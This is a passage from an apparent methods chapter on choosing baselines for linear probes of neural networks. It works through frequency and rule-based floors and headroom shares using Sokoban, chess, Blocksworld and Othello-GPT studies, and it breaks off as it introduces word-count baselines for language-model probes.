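The one-square probe on the raw board is a frequency baseline. Each square shows one of seven symbols, such as a wall, a box or an empty target, and a linear probe on a single square can only learn one fixed prediction for each symbol. This probe predicted "never" for most symbols and "right" for at least one. Its "right" predictions were correct 27.07% of the time on both tasks, which suggests that it made them for boxes. The agent can step onto a box's square only by pushing the box ahead of it, so the two tasks' labels always agree on those squares. A fixed guess among four directions would also be expected to be correct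 about this often.

Macro F1 shows the gap between the board and the activations much more clearly than accuracy does. For pushes, the three-by-three probe is roughly 92% accurate on the raw board and 99% accurate on layer 2, but its macro F1 scores are 0.52 and 0.95.

Including neighbouring squares in the probe's input doubled the scores from the raw board but added only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores from activations. Bush and colleagues conclude from this that the network stores its prediction for a square at the matching position in its activations. The evidence is strongest for layer 2, and at layer 1 the neighbours still added 0.07 or 0.08.

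The comparison with the raw board isn't entirely fair. The network repeatedly passes information between neighbouring squares, so the activations at one square can depend on distant parts of the board, while the baseline uses only one or nine squares. The baseline also applies the same weights at every square and has no input for the time step, so it can't learn that the agent rarely visits some squares or that "never" becomes more common towards the end of an episode. But position and time alone are weak predictors of whether a box will go up or left, so adding them to the baseline seems unlikely to close a gap this large.

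In another experiment, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Macro F1 rose over those rounds. Guessing from label frequencies cannot explain the rise, because the board and the labels stayed the same throughout.

Their baseline also helped Bush and colleagues conclude that the network plans in terms of squares and not as a list of moves. If the agent planned by listing its next ten moves in order, probes should be able to predict the move it will make in, say, six steps. Bush and colleagues gave these probes all of a layer's activations and scored them by accuracy, because the moves are more evenly distributed. The probes were only slightly more accurate than those given the raw board.

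In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on harder levels and reported F1 scores of 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent. Their boards are 10 by 10 with a wall around the edge, so 36 of the 100 squares are always wall, where "no visit" is always the correct label. Predicting "no visit" on these squares would raise a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't raise the F1 scores for the four directions. Bush and colleagues had left the outer wall out of their boards.

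### Which piece is on which square

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games. The models receive only the written moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learn to predict the next character. Karvonen then trained a separate linear probe for each square to predict which of 13 classes it belongs to, either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player.

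The best probes were right on 99.6% of squares for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model. On networks with the same design but random weights, they still reached about 75%. The F1 scores for the 8-layer model show where those 75% come from. For pieces, the first figure is for the player to move and the second for the opponent:

| Contents of the square | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
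| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| King | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.68, 0.66 |
| Rook | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Pawn | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| Queen | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Knight | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Bishop | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.48 |

Always guessing "empty" would score zero for every piece, so the probes on the untrained network must use something more, most likely the pieces' starting squares. Knights and bishops tend to leave their starting squares early and have the lowest scores, while kings, rooks and many pawns stay longer and have the highest. A probe that has learned what its square usually holds at each stage of the game would produce this pattern.

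Either way, frequencies can't explain the trained models' scores. Training cut the error rate from about 25% to below 1% and raised scores most for the pieces that were hardest to guess.

Karvonen met the same problem when he probed for a quantity. He had a probe predict White's rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and it was off by 150 points on average. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so any guess near the middle was close, and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. Karvonen then dropped the middle of the range and had the probe separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. The best accuracies were 90.5% for the trained models and 70.2% for the untrained ones.

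### Leaving out the easy squares

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation about starting squares directly in a later study of the 8-layer design, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. Then they rebuilt each board from whichever of these features were active and scored the result by F1, leaving out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares.

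Without the second rule, which leaves out starting squares, features from the model's first layer scored 0.52 instead of 0.01, even though that layer contains very little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues explain that early in a game, the place in the transcript is enough to reconstruct most of the board. So a baseline with one guess per square and turn can account for almost all of a score of 0.52.

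Leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares lowered the score of a linear probe on the sixth layer only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98. With the same squares left out, a linear probe on an untrained network scored only 0.26. Excluding these easy cases widened the gap between the trained and untrained networks, and the probe could still detect what the trained network had learned.

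Karvonen and colleagues also probed for facts that matter to a player. These are the F1 scores of linear probes on both networks:

| Fact about the player to move | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Can still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.68 | 0.01 |

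The trained model has a perfect score for queens and its lowest score for forks, but training the model raised the queen score by only 0.15 and the fork score by 0.67. Both players start with a queen and often keep it for a long time. If the player to move had one in 74% of positions, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.85. For rare facts, a probe that finds no useful information answers "no" every time and scores zero. The scores in the untrained column therefore partly measure how common each fact is.

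A zero in that column doesn't prove that a fact is hard to work out, either. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", so a program could tell whether the player is in check by looking for that one character. The probe on the untrained network failed to detect check, perhaps because random weights carry little information about previous characters to the position where the probe reads the activations.

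### From squares to whole boards

Even an accuracy of 99% per square can be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a probe is right on 99.2% of squares. A board has 64 of them, so the average number of wrong squares per board is

64 × 0.008 = 0.51

or about one error for every two boards. How many boards are completely right depends on how the errors cluster. If no board has more than one error, 51% of boards contain an error and only 49% are perfect. If the errors fall together on a few boards where everything is wrong, 99.2% are perfect. With independent errors the figure would be 0.992⁶⁴, or 60%.

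In chess, errors probably come in pairs, because a probe that puts a knight on the wrong square usually also gets the knight's true square wrong. If every faulty board had exactly two errors, a probe with 99.2% accuracy per square would get 74% of boards entirely right.

Karvonen's probes get an average of 0.26 squares per board wrong for the 16-layer model, 0.58 for the 8-layer model, and about 16 for the untrained networks. The 8-layer model's probe makes more than twice as many errors as the 16-layer model's, though their accuracies (99.1% and 99.6%) differ by only half a percentage point.

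The per-square score fairly summarizes how well a probe reads individual squares. Supporting a claim that the model "tracks the board" also requires the share of boards on which the probe gets every square right, preferably broken down by turn, because the first few boards of a game are so easy to guess.

### Objects that stay where they were

Researchers have also asked whether language models keep track of changing situations in stories and instructions. One common dataset is Alchemy. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) explains that each text lists what some beakers contain and then gives instructions, such as pouring one beaker into another. The task is to say what each beaker holds at the end.

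The natural frequency guess is that nothing has happened to a given beaker. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports how well this does on Alchemy and on TextWorld, a set of computer-generated text adventures:

| Guess that nothing has changed | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objects right | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Whole situations right | 0.0% | 9.7% |

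A probe with 75% accuracy on individual TextWorld objects would thus have shown almost nothing, even though many objects have several properties and chance accuracy would be far lower. The whole-situation score is much harder to reach with this guess, because a single change makes it fail.

Another approach is to separate easy cases from hard cases. Kim and Schuster's boxes task from 2023 describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. If no operation touches a box, copying its original description gives the right answer. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes these cases from those in which the model must follow a change.

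Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, probed models on a version of this task to find out whether a model updates the contents of each box as it reads or works them out only at the end. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained 100 probes, one for each possible object, to predict whether the object is in a given box. A box holds at most three objects, so for any box at least 97 of the 100 correct answers are "no".

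To make the test harder, they counted only objects that the text mentions. That helps less than it might seem. Their example text mentions nine objects and ends with eight of them in the seven boxes. Asking about every object and every box gives 63 questions, and "no" is the right answer to 55 of them, or 87%. Tang and colleagues were aware of the danger, and for some probes they also reported precision and recall for the objects that are present. For the model CodeLlama-13B the results were:

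| Where the probe reads the activations | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the final sentence | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the final sentence | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, and both are close to what always answering "no" would achieve in the example. But precision and recall show that the contents of the box are much easier to read at the last word. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that the model gathers the information only once the text has named the box. They trained all these probes with extra weight on the rare answer, which helps explain how a probe can produce so many false alarms and still have high accuracy.

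### Valid actions and true facts in plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained the language model Gemma 2 9B to write plans for two classic puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm builds a given stack of blocks by moving one block at a time. In Logistics, a simplified delivery problem, an airplane carries packages between cities. The researchers then probed the model for whether a proposed next action is valid.

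Few actions are. With n blocks, the arm could in principle pick up or put down any of n blocks, and stack or unstack any of n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which makes 2n² actions. If the arm is empty, each block with nothing on top allows exactly one valid action, so there are at most n. If the arm is holding a block, it can put it on the table or on one of at most n − 1 others, which is again at most n. The valid share is therefore never more than

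n / 2n² = 1 / 2n

or 10% with five blocks. Emami and colleagues found that invalid actions often made up over 90% of their labels. They chose F1 for this reason, with "valid" as the positive class. Their probes came close to 1.0 from the middle layers onward, which label frequencies can't explain.

Results varied more for facts about the blocks. The probe for whether the arm is empty was nearly perfect, but the probes for whether a particular block is on another did poorly. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of labels may explain the difference. The arm is empty about half the time, but with five blocks, at most 4 of the 20 possible "on" relations can hold at once. As with the imaginary probe B, a probe with equally good information gets a lower F1 when the fact is rarer.

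But rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. If the arm is full half the time, it holds each of five blocks only about 10% of the time, so "holding" is also rare. Yet "on" is the only Blocksworld relation that Emami and colleagues single out as poorly encoded.

The wording of the latest action may matter more. The probes read the activations at that action and predict the facts that hold after it. After a valid "put-down" or "stack" the arm is always empty, and after a valid "pick-up" or "unstack" it is always full. Guessing the arm's state from these four words alone would therefore always be right. The action also names the block that the arm is holding, but whether one block is on another usually depends on earlier actions or the starting position. Logistics has a similar pattern. Every action names the airplane's current location, but a package's location may depend on an action several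 steps earlier, and package locations had the lowest scores.

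## Rule-based baselines, worked through on Othello

A rule-based baseline is the score of a predictor that uses simple, stated facts about the input but leaves out the computation in question. It makes shortcuts explicit. In Blocksworld, for example, the name of the latest action always determines the arm's state, but a frequency baseline would miss this shortcut unless someone happened to group the cases by action name.

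### Building a fair baseline

The researcher must first name that computation. Asking whether a planner "understands Blocksworld" is too vague to settle which facts the baseline must do without. A better question is whether the planner tracks a block through several actions. The baseline may then use the starting position, the latest action and the number of actions so far, but it may not combine the effects of successive actions. It could predict whether block A is on block B from the latest action if that action names block A, and from the starting position otherwise.

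The baseline should include every simple fact that doesn't require the named computation. If it omits a fact that anyone could pick up from the input, the probe gets credit for that fact. But a baseline can also include too much. A program that simulated every action would always be right, so no probe could beat it, however much the planner had learned. "Simple" has no exact definition, so Garg recommends fixing the list of facts before looking at any probe scores. Where several lists are defensible, Garg reports a series of baselines, each adding facts to the last.

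The baseline also needs the same labels as the probe, the same split into training and test data, and about as much fitting effort. If a researcher tries two kinds of probe on eight layers and compares the best with a single hand-written rule, part of the gap in accuracy may come from having sixteen probes to choose from. It is fairer to fit several kinds of classifier to the simple facts too, and to choose among them using data outside the test set.

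### From scores to shares of headroom

The baseline's score is the floor, and the best score that the full input allows is the ceiling. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. For accuracy, the share of headroom is

share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only matches the floor has a share of 0, a probe at the ceiling has a share of 1, and a probe below the floor has a negative share. When the input settles every label, as the list of moves does in a board game, the ceiling is 1. (It is lower when the input leaves some doubt.) The formula then simplifies to

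share = 1 − (probe's error rate / floor's error rate)

which is the net fraction of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate. If the floor is 80%, the error rate has dropped from 20% to 5% and the share is 75%. If the floor is 94%, the share is only 17%.

The share becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. With a floor of 80%, one more percentage point of probe accuracy adds 5 points to the share. With a floor of 98% it adds 50, so random variation in the test sample could decide the result.

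### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a good test case because its rules separate the easy part of the board from the hard part. Two players take turns placing discs, with Black going first, on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

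Discs never move or leave the board, so the list of moves shows directly which squares hold a disc. Their colours are harder to work out because later moves can flip them. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) gives an average of 2.2 flips per move, which comes to about two flips per disc over a full 60-move game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional vectors. Each token names only the square where a player put a disc, so the data doesn't include colours, flips or any description of a board. The model's only task is to predict the next move.

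The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network with random weights. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%. They also trained a version on roughly 110,000 human championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

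### How often "empty" is right

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest baseline for this task needs no data. After t moves, 4 + t squares hold a disc and 60 − t are empty, so always guessing "empty" is right on

(60 − t) / 64

of the squares. The model reads at most 59 moves. As t runs from 1 to 59, the average number of empty squares is 30, so the guess is right 30/64 = 46.9% of the time.

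This calculation resolves a conflict in how Li and colleagues report the figure. Their main text says the constant guess "yields 52.95%", but a footnote gives the same guess a 47% error rate. The calculation shows that 52.95% must be the error rate and 47% the accuracy, so the footnote has them the wrong way round.

A guess that uses the turn number can do better. From the 39th move on, there are fewer empty squares than half the number of discs, so the more common colour is a better guess than "empty". Switching to that colour at the 39th move raises the average accuracy to at least 55%.

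### Black and white, or mine and yours

The error rates of the probes were as follows. Each range covers the model's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 to 28.9 | 25.4 to 26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 to 24.3 | 9.4 to 12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 to 23.1 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

A simple rule comes close to the error in the first row. About 53% of squares hold a disc. A predictor that used the list of moves to find these squares and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about half of them, or 26.5% of all squares. The untrained network probably preserves much of the information about which squares have been played, and very little about colours.

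Linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better. The best one had an error rate of 20.4%. If it identified every empty square correctly, it got the colour of 38% of the discs wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The nonlinear probe's error rate fell to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

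Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine", for discs that belong to the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's. In their tests, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% on the old ones.

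The two sets of labels are equivalent to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but not to a linear probe. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m and p have the same sign:

| m | p | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
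| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

Suppose the activations hold m and p along two separate directions. A linear probe for black discs computes am + bp + c, which must be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the scores in the first two rows cancels a and b and leaves 2c, so c must be positive, but the last two rows also sum to 2c, which requires c to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two signs, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

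So the original labels had hidden a linear feature. A linear probe may score low only because its labels don't match the categories the network uses. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a related problem in Sudoku. The network organizes its information by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, whereas researchers would naturally probe for the digit in each cell, as they probe for the state of each square in Othello.

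The new labels also allow a more compact probe. A set of linear probes for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built all 192 from one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared set of weights that connects them to the activations. This probe was 99% accurate with less than 60% as many parameters as the separate probes. Its label vectors needed only two dimensions, one that separates empty squares from discs and one that separates the two players. This fits the mine/yours account but isn't independent evidence for it, because Lee and colleagues trained the probe on mine/yours labels.

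Li and colleagues' linear probes were right on 71% to 73% of squares when the network had random weights, but Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. Always guessing "empty" beats the lower figures, so they aren't a usable baseline. They are close to the 33% expected from picking one of three labels at random, so that probe may not have learned even the label frequencies. If Nanda and colleagues' figures were error rates, the accuracies would be 63% to 66%, which still wouldn't match Li and colleagues' results. Nanda and colleagues' frequency baseline is more useful. It makes one guess for each square at each turn, based on 60,000 games, and is right 61.8% of the time.

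### Three floors for one board

None of these baselines takes into account which player placed each disc. Garg added this information in stages to test how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips.

All three of Garg's baselines use the move number and the position of the square. The second also uses the last four moves: whether the square was one of them, which player made the move, and how far the square is from the latest disc. The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago. These additions amount to the board as it would look if discs never flipped, plus the age of each disc.

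Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 random games and split the data so that no game was used for both training and testing. For each floor, Garg fitted linear models, small neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), and kept whichever worked best on a separate set of games. The table shows the results for black/white labels and two baselines calculated from the number of discs on the board.

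| Information used | All squares | Squares with a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "empty") | 0.47 | 0 |
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Which squares hold a disc, with a coin toss for colour | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Who placed each disc and when, without flips | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The second row reproduces Nanda and colleagues' 61.8% by a different method. The predictor's accuracy on discs is below 50% because it can't always determine that a square holds a disc, and often outputs "empty".

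With placement information, all the remaining errors are wrong colours. The floor gets 64% of discs right, partly because age and position indicate how likely a disc is to have flipped. Older discs have had more chances to flip, and a disc in a corner can never flip because no line can enclose it. The remaining 20% of squares are the headroom, which measures what the flips add. Garg left out the computation of these flips.

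### Shares of headroom for the four probes

Garg also trained new probes on the same positions. The linear black/white probe was right on 74.5% of squares. Above the first floor, its share of headroom is

(0.745 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.33

but above the placement floor it is

(0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.28

Garg's own figure is −0.30, because the floor is slightly higher than 0.80. The linear probe for the mine/yours labels (Garg calls them mine/theirs) was right on 98.6% of squares. The placement floor for those labels is 0.81, and the share is

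(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93

or 0.92 before rounding. Garg's figures for all four probes are:

| Probe | Accuracy | Above move number and position | Above recent moves | Above placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white | 0.745 | 33% | 24% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white | 0.892 | 72% | 68% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours | 0.986 | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Nonlinear, mine/yours | 0.985 | 96% | 95% | 92% |

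The choice of baseline hardly affects the mine/yours results. Even a predictor with the full history of placements makes more than ten times as many errors as the linear probe. For the linear black/white probe, however, the choice of baseline decides the conclusion. The probe seems to achieve a third of the possible improvement over a baseline that ignores who placed each disc, but it achieves no improvement over one that takes this into account.

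A negative share means that the probe is less accurate than the placement floor, which uses a record of who placed each disc. If the linear black/white probe gets every empty square right, its 74.5% accuracy corresponds to naming the colour of about 53% of discs correctly. In that case, its predictions show where the discs are but carry little information about their colours.

The −30% also partly reflects fitting effort, because Garg compared a linear probe with a floor built from boosted trees. When Garg refitted the placement floor with only linear models, its accuracy on black/white labels fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and the share rose to −7%. But this comparison may favor the probe too much. The placement features record whether the player about to move or the opponent placed each disc, so a linear model that converts them to black or white has the same problem with signs as the probe. On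 mine/yours labels, which avoid this problem, the linear floor still reaches 0.80. If the features recorded black and white directly, the linear floor for those labels would presumably also be near 0.80, and the share would return to about −30%. The share is negative with either set of features, so the probe shows no sign of the flips.

The 45% for the nonlinear black/white probe is probably much too low. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, while the floor could pool examples from all 64 squares. Garg therefore describes the new probes' accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, trained on much more data, had an error rate of 1.7%, which gives a share of about 91% against the floor's 20%. The two tests used different games, but both sets were random, so the comparison is reasonable. Too little training data doesn't explain the linear black/white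 result, since even Li and colleagues' best linear probe, with an error rate of 20.4%, only about matches the floor.

### Changing the flips

The headroom depends on both the floor and the game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* uses several variants of Othello, including one without flips. In that variant, a record of who placed each disc gives the whole board, so the placement floor is 100% and there is no headroom. Even a probe with 99% accuracy would be no evidence that the model represents more than the list of moves. Another variant averages 0.27 flips per move, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello, so its headroom above placement should lie between that of the no-flip variant and that of the standard game.

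Flips can also be the label. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which discs flipped on the latest move, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. They chose F1 because flips are rare. The average move flips 2.2 discs, so only about 3% of squares are positive.

Another option is to keep the moves the same and change their effect on the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. On the squares where the boards differ, any fixed rule that ignores flips gives the same answer for both games, so it is wrong for at least one. Yet Chawla and colleagues could read both boards from the network's activations. For the variant game, accuracy on the squares where the boards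 differ was highest at the fifth layer and declined as the game went on.

They also probed for which of the two games the moves came from. As a baseline, they trained a linear probe on a table showing only which move came at which turn. Probes on the network's first four layers did no better than this baseline, while probes on the last four were about 90% accurate. Without the baseline, the early layers' scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the network was already identifying the game.

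### What if the network itself uses local rules?

Othello-GPT may do something between applying simple rules and working out the board, although a rule-based floor may seem to assume that it does one or the other. A program for the game would update the board after each move, starting from the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't work this way because it would need as many layers as the game has moves, and it has eight layers while a game can have 60 moves. The network must therefore find the colours by some other method, and a large number of rules of thumb, each covering a few squares, is a plausible one.

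*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes direct evidence for such rules, a neuron from earlier work. If someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who made the move. This is often correct, but not always, because A4 may have been legal because of a different line, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 stay as they were.

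To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each one. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the contents of each square, the latest move and the latest flips, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern also reduced the model's predictions for that pattern more than for a control pattern. The other neurons may follow rules too long for these trees to express, or no rules at all.

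However, the neurons that the trees fit best were in the later layers, where the network turns the board into legal moves. Singh and colleagues think that the earlier layers build up the board in a more distributed way. So their results are better evidence for local rules about which moves are legal than for rules about colours.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, suggest that models trained on Othello keep track of "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, but not necessarily all of it. When they trained such a model further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced frequently matched those on the true one.

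In a second test, Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained models further on a few examples. A model that relies on the board state should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 with earlier training on Othello and 0.71 without it, where 1 is perfect. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues connect this with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT computes with "bags of heuristics" rather than one coherent model of the game.

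These results are compatible with the probes' 99% accuracy. A probe tests what a classifier can read from fixed activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on as it learns a new task. A network could hold the state of nearly every square in its activations and still generalize according to legal moves, because it learned to predict them.

Other findings support the idea that the network uses less than the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often emerged at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, a simpler check may be enough to find the legal moves. Chawla and colleagues tested a variant where enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping. Random games of this variant soon include moves that standard Othello forbids, so almost no training sequence is legal in both games after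 about 12 moves. Tracking the variant's board would therefore have helped little in training, and the network mostly didn't do it. On sequences that are legal in both games, probes at the fifth layer were 99% accurate for the standard board but only 67% for the variant's.

Squares that don't affect the current legal moves may still matter later in the game. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward it for computing in advance what only later predictions need. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic model. But that model was also worse at the game and less stable in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

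Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue the opposite. They trained seven language models on Othello, found that the models had learned similar board features, and consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the board. The agreement shows that the result isn't specific to one network, but it is weaker evidence of how the networks compute the board, because seven collections of local rules that approximate the same game would also agree.

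### What a rule-based floor can still show

The placement floor excludes only the effect of flips, not rules in general. A share of 92% means the activations carry most of the information about colours that placement alone can't supply. The share would be the same whether the network obtained that information from one general procedure or from thousands of rules like the one for A4. Chawla and colleagues define "world model" in a way that fits this reading, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game, however the network arrived at it.

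Someone who wants to rule out local rules as well needs a higher floor. Garg notes that a baseline with approximate flips would score above 0.80 and lower every share. Suppose a few hundred local rules brought the floor up to 0.95. The share for the linear mine/yours probe would fall from 92% to

(0.986 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.72

With enough rules, the floor would reach 0.986 and the share would fall to zero, even though the network had not changed. The baseline would then include an approximation of the computation it was meant to exclude. The result would show that local rules are enough to explain the probe's accuracy, but not that the network uses them.

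Positions where the local rules give the wrong colour would be more informative. If the probe is also wrong there, the network probably relies on something like those rules. If the probe is right, the network must do something more.

The same approach works for labels other than the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied whether Othello-GPT's activations reveal illegal moves. A move can be illegal because the square is already occupied, or because the square is empty but the disc would enclose nothing. Their detector uses no labels and measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It had an AUROC of 0.76 for moves that enclose nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares.

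These two scores should be compared with different baselines. Whether a move encloses anything depends on the discs' colours, which change when discs are flipped. But a move to an occupied square either repeats an earlier token or names one of the four centre squares, so a one-line program that checks the list of moves would catch every case and have an AUROC of 1. The detector's score on occupied squares is far below that, though the detector may still be useful in settings where nobody knows the rules.

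## Word-count baselines for probes of language models

The rules of a board game make it fairly clear which facts a baseline can use without doing the computation in question. The placement floor for Othello, for example, includes who placed each disc and when, but not the flips. With language, nobody could list in advance every word or phrase that tends to go with a harmful request or a false statement. Researchers therefore use a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that learns these cues from the same labelled examples as the probe but without access to the model's activations.

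### From words to a score

A word-count baseline first turns each text into a list of counts, one for each word in the training data, showing how often that word occurs in the text. Many baselines also count pairs of neighbouring words, or short sequences of characters, which capture word endings and spellings.

Very common words say little about the label, so researchers often apply TF-IDF weighting (short for "term frequency, inverse document frequency"). In its simplest form,

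weight = count × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If 500 of 1,000 prompts contain "how" and 10 contain "Python", one occurrence of "how" has a weight of 0.69 and one of "Python" has a weight of 4.6.

The second step is to train a classifier on these numbers. Naive Bayes, which normally uses the plain counts, adds up the evidence from each word:

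score = ln(share harmful / share harmless) + Σ count × ln[P(word given harmful) / P(word given harmless)]

A positive score means "harmful". The method is called naive because it treats the words in a text as independent within each class. For example, the question "How can I kill a Python process?" scores ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.69 if the classes are equal in size, "kill" is 20 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, "Python" is a tenth as common, and the other words are equally common in both. The classifier therefore labels this harmless question harmful, at odds of two to one.

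Logistic regression also computes a weighted sum, but it fits all the weights jointly, so it can account for words that tend to occur together. It is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations, so the comparison is fairly even.

The choice of what to count can matter. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried four baselines on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as the Python question does, and the unsafe ones use the same words in harmful requests ("How can I kill a person?"). The AUROC was 0.508 for prompt length alone, 0.679 for single words, 0.680 for single words and pairs, and 0.728 for sequences of three to five characters. Using only single words would have overstated the probe's advantage by about 0.05.

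### What the baseline leaves out

A text-only baseline has almost all the information that the activations contain, in the strict sense of information, but it can interpret the text using only what it learns from the labelled examples. A classifier trained on place names may learn that places whose names have a certain ending are often in France, but it cannot locate a town whose name resembles nothing in those examples. A language model's training text may have included information about that town.

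Garg therefore treats a probe's improvement over a text-only baseline as a mixture of the knowledge the model gained in training and the computation it performs on the input.

The ceiling is also less certain than in a board game, because nobody knows how accurately a place's coordinates can be predicted from its name. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which makes the share of headroom too low if the true ceiling is lower. The estimated floor can make the share too high, because a better text classifier would raise the floor. Because of these two possible errors, the shares for language models are only rough estimates.

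This baseline needs no access to the model, so anyone with the texts, the labels and the train-test split can compute it, even for a result published years earlier. Garg did so for three well-known claims about language models, which concern places and dates, the truth of statements, and the characteristics of users.

### Where word counts match the probe

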